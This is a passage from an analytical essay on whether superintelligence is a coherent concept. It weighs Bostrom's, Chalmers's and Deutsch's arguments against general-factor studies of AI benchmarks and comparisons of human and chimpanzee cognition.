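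Tasks with a perfect score, such as noughts and crosses, raise a different problem. They don't stop a machine from dominating people, because dominance allows ties, but they do stop it from greatly exceeding people. Taking speed into account sometimes solves this. A careful adult can count a box of eggs without a mistake, but a machine that counts a million boxes correctly in the same time is far better at the job. In noughts and crosses, however, playing faster doesn't make a draw a better result.

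Dominance can fail completely when being human is part of the task. A widow can tell a support group what it was like to lose her husband, but no machine has that experience to share. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) raises the more ambitious possibility that machines might be unable to emulate human emotional intelligence if it results from a limit on communication. People can work out far more than they can communicate, while computers can pass on results about as fast as they produce them. But the way people acquired a skill need not be the only way to acquire it, and a machine could learn to guess what people leave unsaid without having the same limit. The widow is a better example, though a defender can reply that her advantage comes from her history rather than her cognitive performance, or can count such tasks among the exceptions that "virtually" allows.

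### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom himself doesn't always put superintelligence on one scale. His book describes three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several factors of ten. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective superintelligence** comes from many lesser minds working together. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.
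- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Some people cannot recognise or hum a simple tune although their other abilities are normal. Bostrom infers that there may be useful mental talents that every human lacks.

Bostrom thinks there may be no definite way to rank the three forms by what they can do directly. A fast mind is best at long chains of steps that have to happen in order. A large group is best at work that its members can divide up, such as designing the parts of a spacecraft. Neither advantage would necessarily help with a problem that requires a new way of thinking. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*. But any of the three forms could eventually invent the others, so *Superintelligence 5* summarises them as able to do the same things in the long run.

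The speed form, like the faster human mind on Kelly's list, is the easiest to reconcile with dominance. It is less certain that the collective form fits. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimates that between 1800 and 2000 the number of significant discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so total output hardly changed. The commenter blames poor organisation, since nobody can keep up with so much research. Others answer that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, says each experiment had to be much harder than the last. On either explanation, MegaEarth would produce much less than a million times our science, and perhaps not enough to count as a superintelligence.

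Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and a mind that writes a thesis in an afternoon performs far better than one that takes four years, whether or not it is a new kind of mind. This weakens the objection that the speed and collective forms are only ordinary intelligence with better equipment, although Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. The objection is more damaging to people who expect a superintelligence to have ideas that no human could ever grasp, because only quality superintelligence would meet that expectation.

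### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, argues that no mind could be beyond human understanding. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, he starts from the claim, much as Hassabis and Musk do, that the brain is a universal computer, able to run any program if it has enough time and memory. He adds that people can extend the brain's speed and memory with the same technology that a faster machine uses. Even if an alien brain had a special part for ideas that human brains can't hold, he says, that part would itself be a computer, so engineers could build a device that did the same job and connect it to a human brain. He concludes that people and AI can understand the same range of ideas.

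Deutsch also responds to the astronomer Martin Rees in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, just as they have long used pencil and paper. If the obstacle is anything else, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". That seems too quick, because Rees could hold that every part of the world has an explanation but that some explanations are too complicated for us.

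Commenters in the same discussion also object that a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which nobody has, so a limit on memory can become a limit on which theories someone can think about. One reply is that people can make more memory whenever they need it. But writing a result in a notebook is different from understanding it. A small child could follow written rules for manipulating the symbols of logic without knowing what the exercise was for. Another commenter says that gradual additions to the brain might eventually let a person understand anything, but that this person might be unable to explain it to their present self.

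In the interview, Patel asks Deutsch whether everyone could come up with quantum computing, given that more than a fifth of American adults can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch says that, except in cases of brain damage, the obstacle is "software", meaning the knowledge and interests people have acquired, and that they could acquire others. He also guesses that engineers could give an ape a fully human intellect by rearranging its neurons.

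The ape example shows that Deutsch's claim conflicts little with Bostrom's definition. Deutsch's claim concerns what a mind could eventually do with the right knowledge and enough additions, while Bostrom's definition concerns how well minds perform. Even if apes could in principle acquire a human intellect, people are far better than apes at physics today. Likewise, anyone with enough paper could work out a chess program's next move by hand, but it would take much longer than a lifetime. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers makes a similar point against the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that ordinary computers could never build a superintelligence. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computer, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. If Deutsch is right, he rules out at most a superintelligence whose ideas people could never understand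 with any amount of help.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

In his original paper, Chalmers presents the intelligence explosion as a progression from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He acknowledges that this assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He then tries to do without these assumptions in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence".

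Chalmers replaces intelligence with two specific abilities, G and H. G must be *self-amplifying*, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with at least proportionately more of it. H is an ability that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. He argues that if people can build a system with more G than they have, both abilities will explode unless something intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop.

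If human programming skill is 1 and people can build a system with a skill of 1.1, that system can build one with at least 1.21, which can build one with at least 1.331, because the ability to build such systems grows at least in proportion to programming skill. After 49 generations, the skill is more than a hundred times the human level. Chalmers requires less of H, here reasoning ability, which can lag behind G, here programming skill, provided that H passes any given level once G is high enough. If a hundredfold gain in reasoning required a thousandfold gain in programming, it would take 73 generations.

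The argument never adds abilities together, so people who reject a single scale can still use it to defend the concept of superintelligence. If G raised every ability of interest in this way, the resulting system would be far ahead of people in each domain. But Chalmers calls the extent to which abilities rise together a substantive open question, and thinks an explosion in programming ability might improve scientific ability more than wisdom or happiness. He adds that the link can be indirect, since a brilliant programmer who isn't happy might still be good at building happy systems.

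The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter a great deal.

Chalmers avoids a general measure of intelligence, but he still needs a measure of G on which "10% more" makes sense. He admits that rescaling a measure can break the argument. On a scale that counts factors of ten, a hundredfold gain in programming is a rise of only two points. He therefore proposes using measures that match people's intuitive judgements of how big a gain is. Returns may also diminish. If the gains in successive generations were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, programming skill would level off about 21% above the human level.

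### The cost of giving up the scale

Bostrom's own account of an intelligence explosion uses the kind of single quantity that dominance lacks. His formula divides the effort and skill that go into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it. If the system does all the work itself, and the difficulty stays constant, the formula becomes:

dI/dt = I/k

The left side is the rate at which the system's intelligence, I, grows, and k is a constant. Since the rate is proportional to I, intelligence grows exponentially. Q's three scores give no value for I, so the equation can't be applied to Q.

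*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom switches between senses of "intelligence" that aren't interchangeable. It finds three in his book: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do, a quantity on a single dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. When Bostrom says that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI because designing AI is a mental task, he is using the first sense. When he says that its intelligence would then grow exponentially, he needs the second. But a broad collection of abilities might have no common cause that a machine could keep improving, and a high score on a single dimension would not guarantee any talent for designing AI.

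The essay argues that the same shift occurs in Bostrom's other arguments. He expects a superintelligence to excel at hacking, research and manipulating people, which is plausible if it can do everything people can. He also says it might want nothing except paperclips. According to the essay, this is plausible for a machine that is only good at planning, but not for one that can also reflect on moral dilemmas and the meaning of life. A commenter replies that some famous intellectuals have been excellent at such reflection and still made terrible moral errors.

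The same commenter calls the single quantity "a red herring", because an AI could improve several abilities at once. The mathematics supports this. Suppose a system's skills at writing software and designing chips start at 2 and 1, and each rises every month by a tenth of the other. They reach 2.1 and 1.2 after one month, 2.22 and 1.41 after two months, and close to 15 each after two years. Their total grows exponentially, by exactly 10% a month, without any variable for general intelligence. Chalmers also allows for this, since he says that G and H may amplify each other.

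Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes AI progress in roughly this way, using three feedback loops instead of one quantity. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more of them. The loops would run at different speeds, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory. A defender who uses this model has more to prove than Bostrom did, because each skill needs its own measure and has to help the others. A skill that fails to improve can hold back the rest. If the chip designer in the example stayed at 1, the programmer would gain only 0.2 points every two months, and growth would no longer be exponential.

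Self-improvement can also happen without an explosion. *When Machines Improve Machines* gives the example of Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which go into computers that help to design the next chips. This has produced steady growth but no explosion. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the assumptions about growth lack support and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has made up for this. Even if he is right, the definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how quickly it must be reached, so a machine that engineers took three centuries to perfect, one skill at a time, could still satisfy it.

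## Do abilities rise together in people and in AI systems?

Chalmers left open how much a machine's other abilities would improve along with its programming skill. The answer also affects the dispute about how to weight different abilities. If minds that are better at mathematics are usually better at forecasting and negotiation too, most weightings will rank minds in much the same order, and it will hardly matter that there is no single correct weighting.

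Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise in perfect step. Suppose testers score many systems on those three abilities, with an equal spread of scores on each, and calculate two overall scores. One uses equal weights, and the other uses the weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 that put System P behind a person. If the abilities are unrelated, the two overall scores have a correlation of 0.79. This rises to 0.93 if each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. If each pair has a correlation of 0.73, it reaches 0.97, and a single level is a fair summary of how those systems differ.

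### How to find a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces this discovery to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman proposed that one hidden quantity, the general factor or g, contributes to every score.

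A test's "loading" is its correlation with the factor. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between them equals one loading multiplied by the other. This makes it possible to work backwards from a table of correlations, such as this invented one:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
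| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the remaining one cancels out the other tests' loadings, and leaves the square of vocabulary's own:

(0.56 × 0.48) ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

So vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, and the same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance (the spread of people's scores) that the factor explains. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, an average of about 50%. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as the usual range in human studies.

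Checking whether one factor is enough takes at least four tests, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. If one factor is enough and a memory test has a correlation of 0.40 with vocabulary, the memory test's loading must be 0.5 and its correlation with arithmetic should be 0.35. If the actual figure were 0.60, memory and arithmetic would have to share something besides the general factor, perhaps practice with numbers. Psychologists do find smaller groups of related abilities like this, and the model of human abilities that Ilić and Gignac use has about sixteen of them below the general factor.

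Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. Its percentages are higher because it also counts some of the variance unique to each test. It gives about 66% for the table above, but it would give 33% even for three unrelated tests.

### What the factor might be

Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical pattern, which is well established, from g as a single capacity that causes the pattern. Boring's comparison of intelligence to an engine's power assumes such a capacity, and later psychologists have suggested that it is the speed or efficiency of the brain. But at least two other models produce the same correlations without any general capacity.

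Godfrey Thomson's sampling model, proposed in 1916, treats the mind as a very large number of small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate to the extent that they use the same elements. If the vocabulary test draws on a random 64% of the elements, arithmetic on 49% and puzzles on 36%, the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is the square root of 0.64 × 0.49, or 0.56. The other pairs give 0.48 and 0.42. These are exactly the figures in the table, so nobody could tell from the table whether a general capacity exists.

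In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, abilities start out unrelated but strengthen one another as they develop. For instance, a child who knows more words learns more from arithmetic lessons. Suppose each of two abilities ends up equal to the child's separate talent for it plus a quarter of the other ability. If the talents are unrelated and vary equally, the abilities will still have a correlation of 0.47, which is within the range usually found in people.

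The best evidence for a single capacity may be that general factors from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. But the sampling model predicts this too, because any large set of tests will draw on most of the elements.

The models of g have different implications for machines. If g is a capacity like the power of an engine, a machine with more of it should be better at everything. If g comes from the way mental tasks overlap in a human brain, a machine's abilities might not rise together, since it might do arithmetic with parts that have nothing to do with vocabulary, as a calculator does. If g comes from abilities helping one another to grow, whether a machine's abilities rise together depends on whether learning one skill makes the next easier to learn. A general factor also describes only how the members of a group differ. Almost every adult can tell a cup from a bowl, so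 a test of this would hardly affect g, but a machine could still fail it.

### Factor studies of AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 591 models on 12 tests from a public website in March 2024. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance. They suggest that the pattern is stronger than in people partly because AI tests are longer and more reliable, and partly because the 12 tests were too alike, with none involving spatial reasoning.

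Four studies from 2026 had similar results: Krakauer's study, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh), and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
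| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (factor) |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% (factor) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% (factor) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% (component) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (component) |

Zhu's 96 entries include several settings of the same model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a more varied set of benchmarks, and there the first component explains only about half the variance.

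Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start by assuming a single scale and then check how well it works. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 1, GPT-4 should score 50% and GPT-5 about 74%.

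Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variance. A model's capability number also closely tracks the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. But the formula's errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers conclude that one number predicts scores well but can't fully describe what AI can do.

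Epoch AI found the same pattern as a weak second component, and named it "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Other studies find more dimensions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing the single score with a small number of skills, and according to Zhu it finds eight. The number of dimensions depends partly on the rule for when to stop looking for more. Under Zhu's rule, there was only one factor, but using three raised the share of variance predicted in scores on work-like benchmarks from 77% to 81%. So the extra dimensions seem real, but they improve predictions only a little.

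After removing the first component (the general factor) from the scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between them had become negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialisation. But removing this component itself makes correlations negative. If the five tests had been equally correlated to begin with, every remaining correlation would have been exactly −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still had a correlation of 0.59 with advanced science, and school arithmetic one of 0.53 with programming, so each pair appears to share something beyond the general factor.

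### Newer models have more of everything

In a primary school, children with bigger feet spell better, because both feet and spelling improve with age. Similarly, Epoch AI warns that AI models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, because the newer ones are better at everything.

This effect alone can produce a strong correlation. Suppose that in three successive years models average 20, 50 and 80 points in both poetry and chemistry. Within each year, every model scores 10 points above or below the average in each subject, and its poetry score doesn't help predict its chemistry score. Across all three years, the correlation between poetry and chemistry scores is still 0.86.

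Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove the effect by comparing each model's scores with what its release date would predict. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share of the total variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to establish that it fell at all. Release date therefore seems to explain some of the general factor but not most of it. The correction may even remove too much, because if a single underlying ability had been driving progress, it would also have risen with the date.

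Models released at the same time also differ in size and budget, so the remaining factor need not be a single ability. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the values set during training. A developer who can afford a larger model can probably also afford more training data on every subject.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made them exceptional at advanced mathematics.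 Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability improved everything.

A superintelligence could exist in either world, because Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on why a system is good at each domain. In the deep world, tests in a few domains would be good evidence about the rest, while in the contingent world every domain would need its own test. A system in the contingent world might also remain poor at anything that developers had no data for or no reason to improve.

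### Rising together from different levels

Abilities can rise together and still be at very different levels. System P scores 300 in mathematics, 110 in forecasting and 60 in negotiation. Suppose two earlier versions scored half and three quarters as much on each test. Across the three versions, every correlation between the tests would be 1, one factor would explain all the variance, and any weighting would rank the versions in the same order. But whether P scores higher overall than a person with 100 on each test would still depend on the weights.

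The factor studies therefore support a single ranking of AI models, but they don't show that people can be placed in it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and models the same kinds of test and found that they had trouble with different things. On puzzles that involve finding the missing pattern in a grid, people averaged 81% with pictures and about 44% with letters and symbols, though only nine people took the version with symbols. Models generally did better with text than with pictures. In another test, which involves searching boxes for hidden tokens, people who could see a record of their earlier moves scored about 0.98 out of 1. With the same record, GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one version when given only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when also given a description in words. Newer models may have closed this gap, since the study used models from 2025.

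The abilities of the leading systems of late 2026 are still uneven. OpenAI has announced progress on long-standing open questions in geometry, cryptography and computational complexity. Yet *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. This is one reviewer's judgement, though Mowshowitz adds that most feedback from other users has also been negative.

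Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports another weakness, found by asking models factual questions and letting them decline to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra got more answers right than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But when it didn't know the right answer, it guessed 59% of the time instead of admitting this. In October, the firm had measured rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Knowing many facts doesn't guarantee that a model will admit ignorance. But some of the difference may reflect policy rather than ability, because a developer could lower the rate by training a model to decline whenever it is in doubt.

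OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate without human help was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Part of the gap may exist because writing this code is harder for people as well as for agents. The report also shows that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight.

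Averages like these can hide further unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as having "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, sometimes among tasks that look alike. It cites a 2023 experiment in which AI helped management consultants considerably with some realistic tasks but worsened their work on others that seemed similar. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so a factor study can find a strong general factor without detecting any of these holes.

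These results fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence, but they don't show that the unevenness will last. If P's successors improved in the same proportions, one with five thirds of P's scores would reach 100 in negotiation, and the next would outscore a person under any weighting. A defender of superintelligence can therefore accept that AI is uneven now and still expect its weakest abilities to pass the human level later, unless some of them can't improve that far.

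### Patterns that would favour each side

If a single ability drives the others, the general factor should remain strong among models released within a few months of each other, but if abilities are separate, it should weaken as developers specialise. Krakauer reports that it has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards.

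But the later group contained only four models, and with four models the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are pure noise. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests, so little except chance separated their scores. Zhu's 79% comes from July 2026 data on newer models and harder tests, and it suggests that the general factor is still strong.

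A weaker factor among the very best models would also be hard to interpret. Height helps in basketball, but it predicts scoring much less well among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index and its physics test, while Astra leads at building 3D scenes and at robotics. A pluralist can point out that neither model leads on all four measures, though both are near the top on each, as a realist can point out.

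Tests on unfamiliar tasks would be more informative. Krumdick and colleagues used a model's answers to just 16 well-chosen questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. But their 163 tasks came from only 27 datasets, so many of the tasks they predicted probably closely resembled ones they had used. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether the general factor predicts the results. However, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them.

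Developers could run a better experiment because they know what their models are trained on. For example, they could train a model only on mathematics and measure whether it also became better at negotiation. A large improvement would favour the deep world. If the model improved at negotiation only after being trained to negotiate, and then still needed separate training to read a customer's intentions, that would favour the contingent world.

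## What the difference between humans and other primates shows

Defenders of superintelligence cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence. Humans appear to be far better at nearly every kind of mental work. If they are, one kind of mind can greatly exceed another, and a superintelligence would be another case of this.

*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* illustrates the gap between humans and other primates with the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Over thirty years, humans won 77 of these prizes and chimpanzees won none. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reflects a real difference in what human brains can do. The same difference lets people invent agriculture, write novels and run military campaigns.

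As a reply to the critics, the argument has three steps:

1. Humans greatly exceed chimpanzees in general cognitive ability, meaning that they do far better in virtually all domains.
2. They do so even though intelligence depends on context and has no single scale.
3. So neither of these facts about intelligence rules out a mind that exceeds humans in the same way.

The difference between humans and other primates is a strong reply to the charge that superintelligence is a contradictory concept. A pluralist who thinks it is meaningless to compare different kinds of mind must also think it is meaningless to compare human and chimpanzee minds, which is hard to believe.

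However, chemistry prizes alone are weak evidence that humans have greater general ability than chimpanzees. Humans chose the subject, and chimpanzees might always win a prize for crossing a forest canopy quickly. A bigger problem is that people's brains were much the same long before anyone did any chemistry, as Narayanan and Kapoor's historical argument implies. The prizes therefore don't show how much of the difference in achievement between modern humans and chimpanzees comes from brains and how much from schools, libraries and laboratories.

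### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Testing very young children reduces the influence of schooling. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from reading. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze.

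The researchers compared two explanations of human abilities. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by about the same amount in both kinds of task. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, the children should have led mainly in the social tasks.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
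| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following food as its hiding place moves | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Locating food by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching food with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Pointing to get hidden food | 72% | 74% | 73% |

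The children did much better than the chimpanzees on the social tasks and about equally well on the physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the results don't support the idea that humans differ from apes only in general intelligence.

The tie in the physical tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. Each participant had only one attempt at the stick task, but that attempt counted for a twelfth of the physical score. Without that task, the children would have averaged about 73% and the chimpanzees 67%. The social result depends less on weighting. Leaving out the copying task, where the gap was widest, would cut the children's lead from 38 points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues also found that the children did better than the chimpanzees at the causal tasks that didn't involve handling a tool. They suggest that the special human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general,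 including other people's thoughts.

Age also affects the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and Nautilus quotes the cognitive scientist Jessica Cantlon as saying that humans develop far more slowly than other primates. At picking the cup with more food in it, she says, a monkey aged one does as well as a child aged three. The toddlers had most of their development ahead of them, so their results are better evidence of where human abilities come from than of how far human adults exceed chimpanzees.

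It is also unclear how well the tests measure the abilities of other animals. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes 37 parrots that matched chimpanzees in the social tasks but did worse in the physical ones, often no better than chance. Apes may have no advantage over monkeys and ravens, or the tests may have missed what apes do better.

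### Comparisons across species

A larger body of evidence does put apes ahead of monkeys. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined decades of experiments on nonhuman primates. In one, experimenters led animals through several rooms and hid food in one of two containers in each. When the animals came back, two chimpanzees chose the right container 90% of the time with ten rooms, while two macaques did so 80% of the time with five. A test with four animals proves little, so Deaner and colleagues looked for a pattern across 30 test procedures covering nine kinds of problem.

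They gave each of 24 genera (groups of closely related species) a single number for general ability. When two genera had taken the same test, these numbers correctly indicated which had done better in 194 of 229 cases, or about 85%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, but the numbers did better partly because they were calculated from the same results. Allowing each genus to be especially good or bad at particular kinds of problem did not improve the 85% figure. Great apes did better than every other group.

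Deaner and colleagues nevertheless consider it a mistake to rank animals on a single scale of intelligence. They expect more data to reveal specialised abilities, and they think several separate abilities may have improved together as apes evolved. Their tests included no social tasks and no humans. But their results show how one group of animals can outperform another across a wide range of problems even if no single scale covers everything animals do.

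Observations of animals outside such tests show a similar pattern. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes work by Reader and Laland, who counted published reports of primates inventing new behaviour, using tools and learning from one another. Species with many reports of one of these behaviours tended to have many reports of the others. The paper also reports that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of the recorded tool use. These animals still lead by a wide margin when the counts are corrected for how much each species has been studied.

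Other researchers look for a general factor among members of the same species. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) argues that the evidence from rodents and primates is consistent with general intelligence, meaning flexible reasoning and learning. It contrasts this with the behaviour of a digging wasp, which measures a hole before putting a larva into it and has to start the whole routine again if interrupted. The paper warns that researchers have hardly begun to check whether the factor in primates reflects such flexibility. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) replies that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait that could have evolved. *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017)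 also raises concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability.

The critics are right that a factor describing how mice differ from one another can't show how far people exceed mice. But the argument from chimpanzees only requires comparing them with humans within each domain, so it doesn't depend on a general factor.

Chimpanzees may have an advantage in a few domains. The best-known candidate is a memory game in which numerals appear on a touchscreen for less than a second and the player then touches their locations in numerical order. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reports that chimpanzees who had practised for a year, with 200 attempts a week, generally performed within the human range with five numerals. With six, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 80% for people. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns had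 two people practise the game, and both matched the accuracy of Ayumu, the most famous chimpanzee player. Even if chimpanzees were clearly better at this game, it would be only one exception, and the word "virtually" allows for that.

### Greater information capacity

Whether the gap tells us anything about machines depends on what caused it. Cantlon and Piantadosi think the main cause is that humans have more information capacity, which is the amount of information a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory and attention in a given time. They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which attribute the gap to a single special skill such as grammar or understanding other minds. A special skill for grammar wouldn't explain why humans are also better at mathematics and making tools.

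They support this with tests that have little to do with any special skill. In one, the learner has to discover that food is always under the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 attempts to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, but children aged three to five averaged 203. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 attempts. In another kind of test, people learned more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, while baboons needed three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.

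Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a difference in amount can produce a new kind of ability. A mind with room for only three items can remember the sequence ABA, but it can't notice the repetition in ABAB. With room for a fourth item, it can discover the rule and continue the sequence indefinitely. Analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also have four parts, so a slightly bigger memory could make the difference between being able to use analogies and not.

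This theory is compatible with the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that apes can do whatever children can until the children are about three and start to handle more complex ideas. If so, Herrmann and colleagues tested children just before the gap opened. The theory may also explain the success of ravens, which belong to a family of birds whose neurons are packed about as densely as those of primates. Brain size alone would be a poor guide to intelligence. Deaner points out in a Grand Valley State University news article that elephants and whales have larger brains than people, but that it is hard to imagine they are smarter.

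The theory's main weakness is that nobody has measured the capacity directly. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that it may vary with the material, so a species might process more information about objects than about social situations. If it varied a lot, "capacity" would be another name for a collection of separate abilities. The children in the odd-one-out test may also have benefited from growing up with toys and with adults who gave them puzzles.

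If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the argument from chimpanzees carries over to machines quite well, because engineers can give a machine more memory and faster connections. They draw a similar parallel, noting that researchers once tried to build expert knowledge into programs for chess and speech recognition, but simpler methods with more computing power eventually did better.

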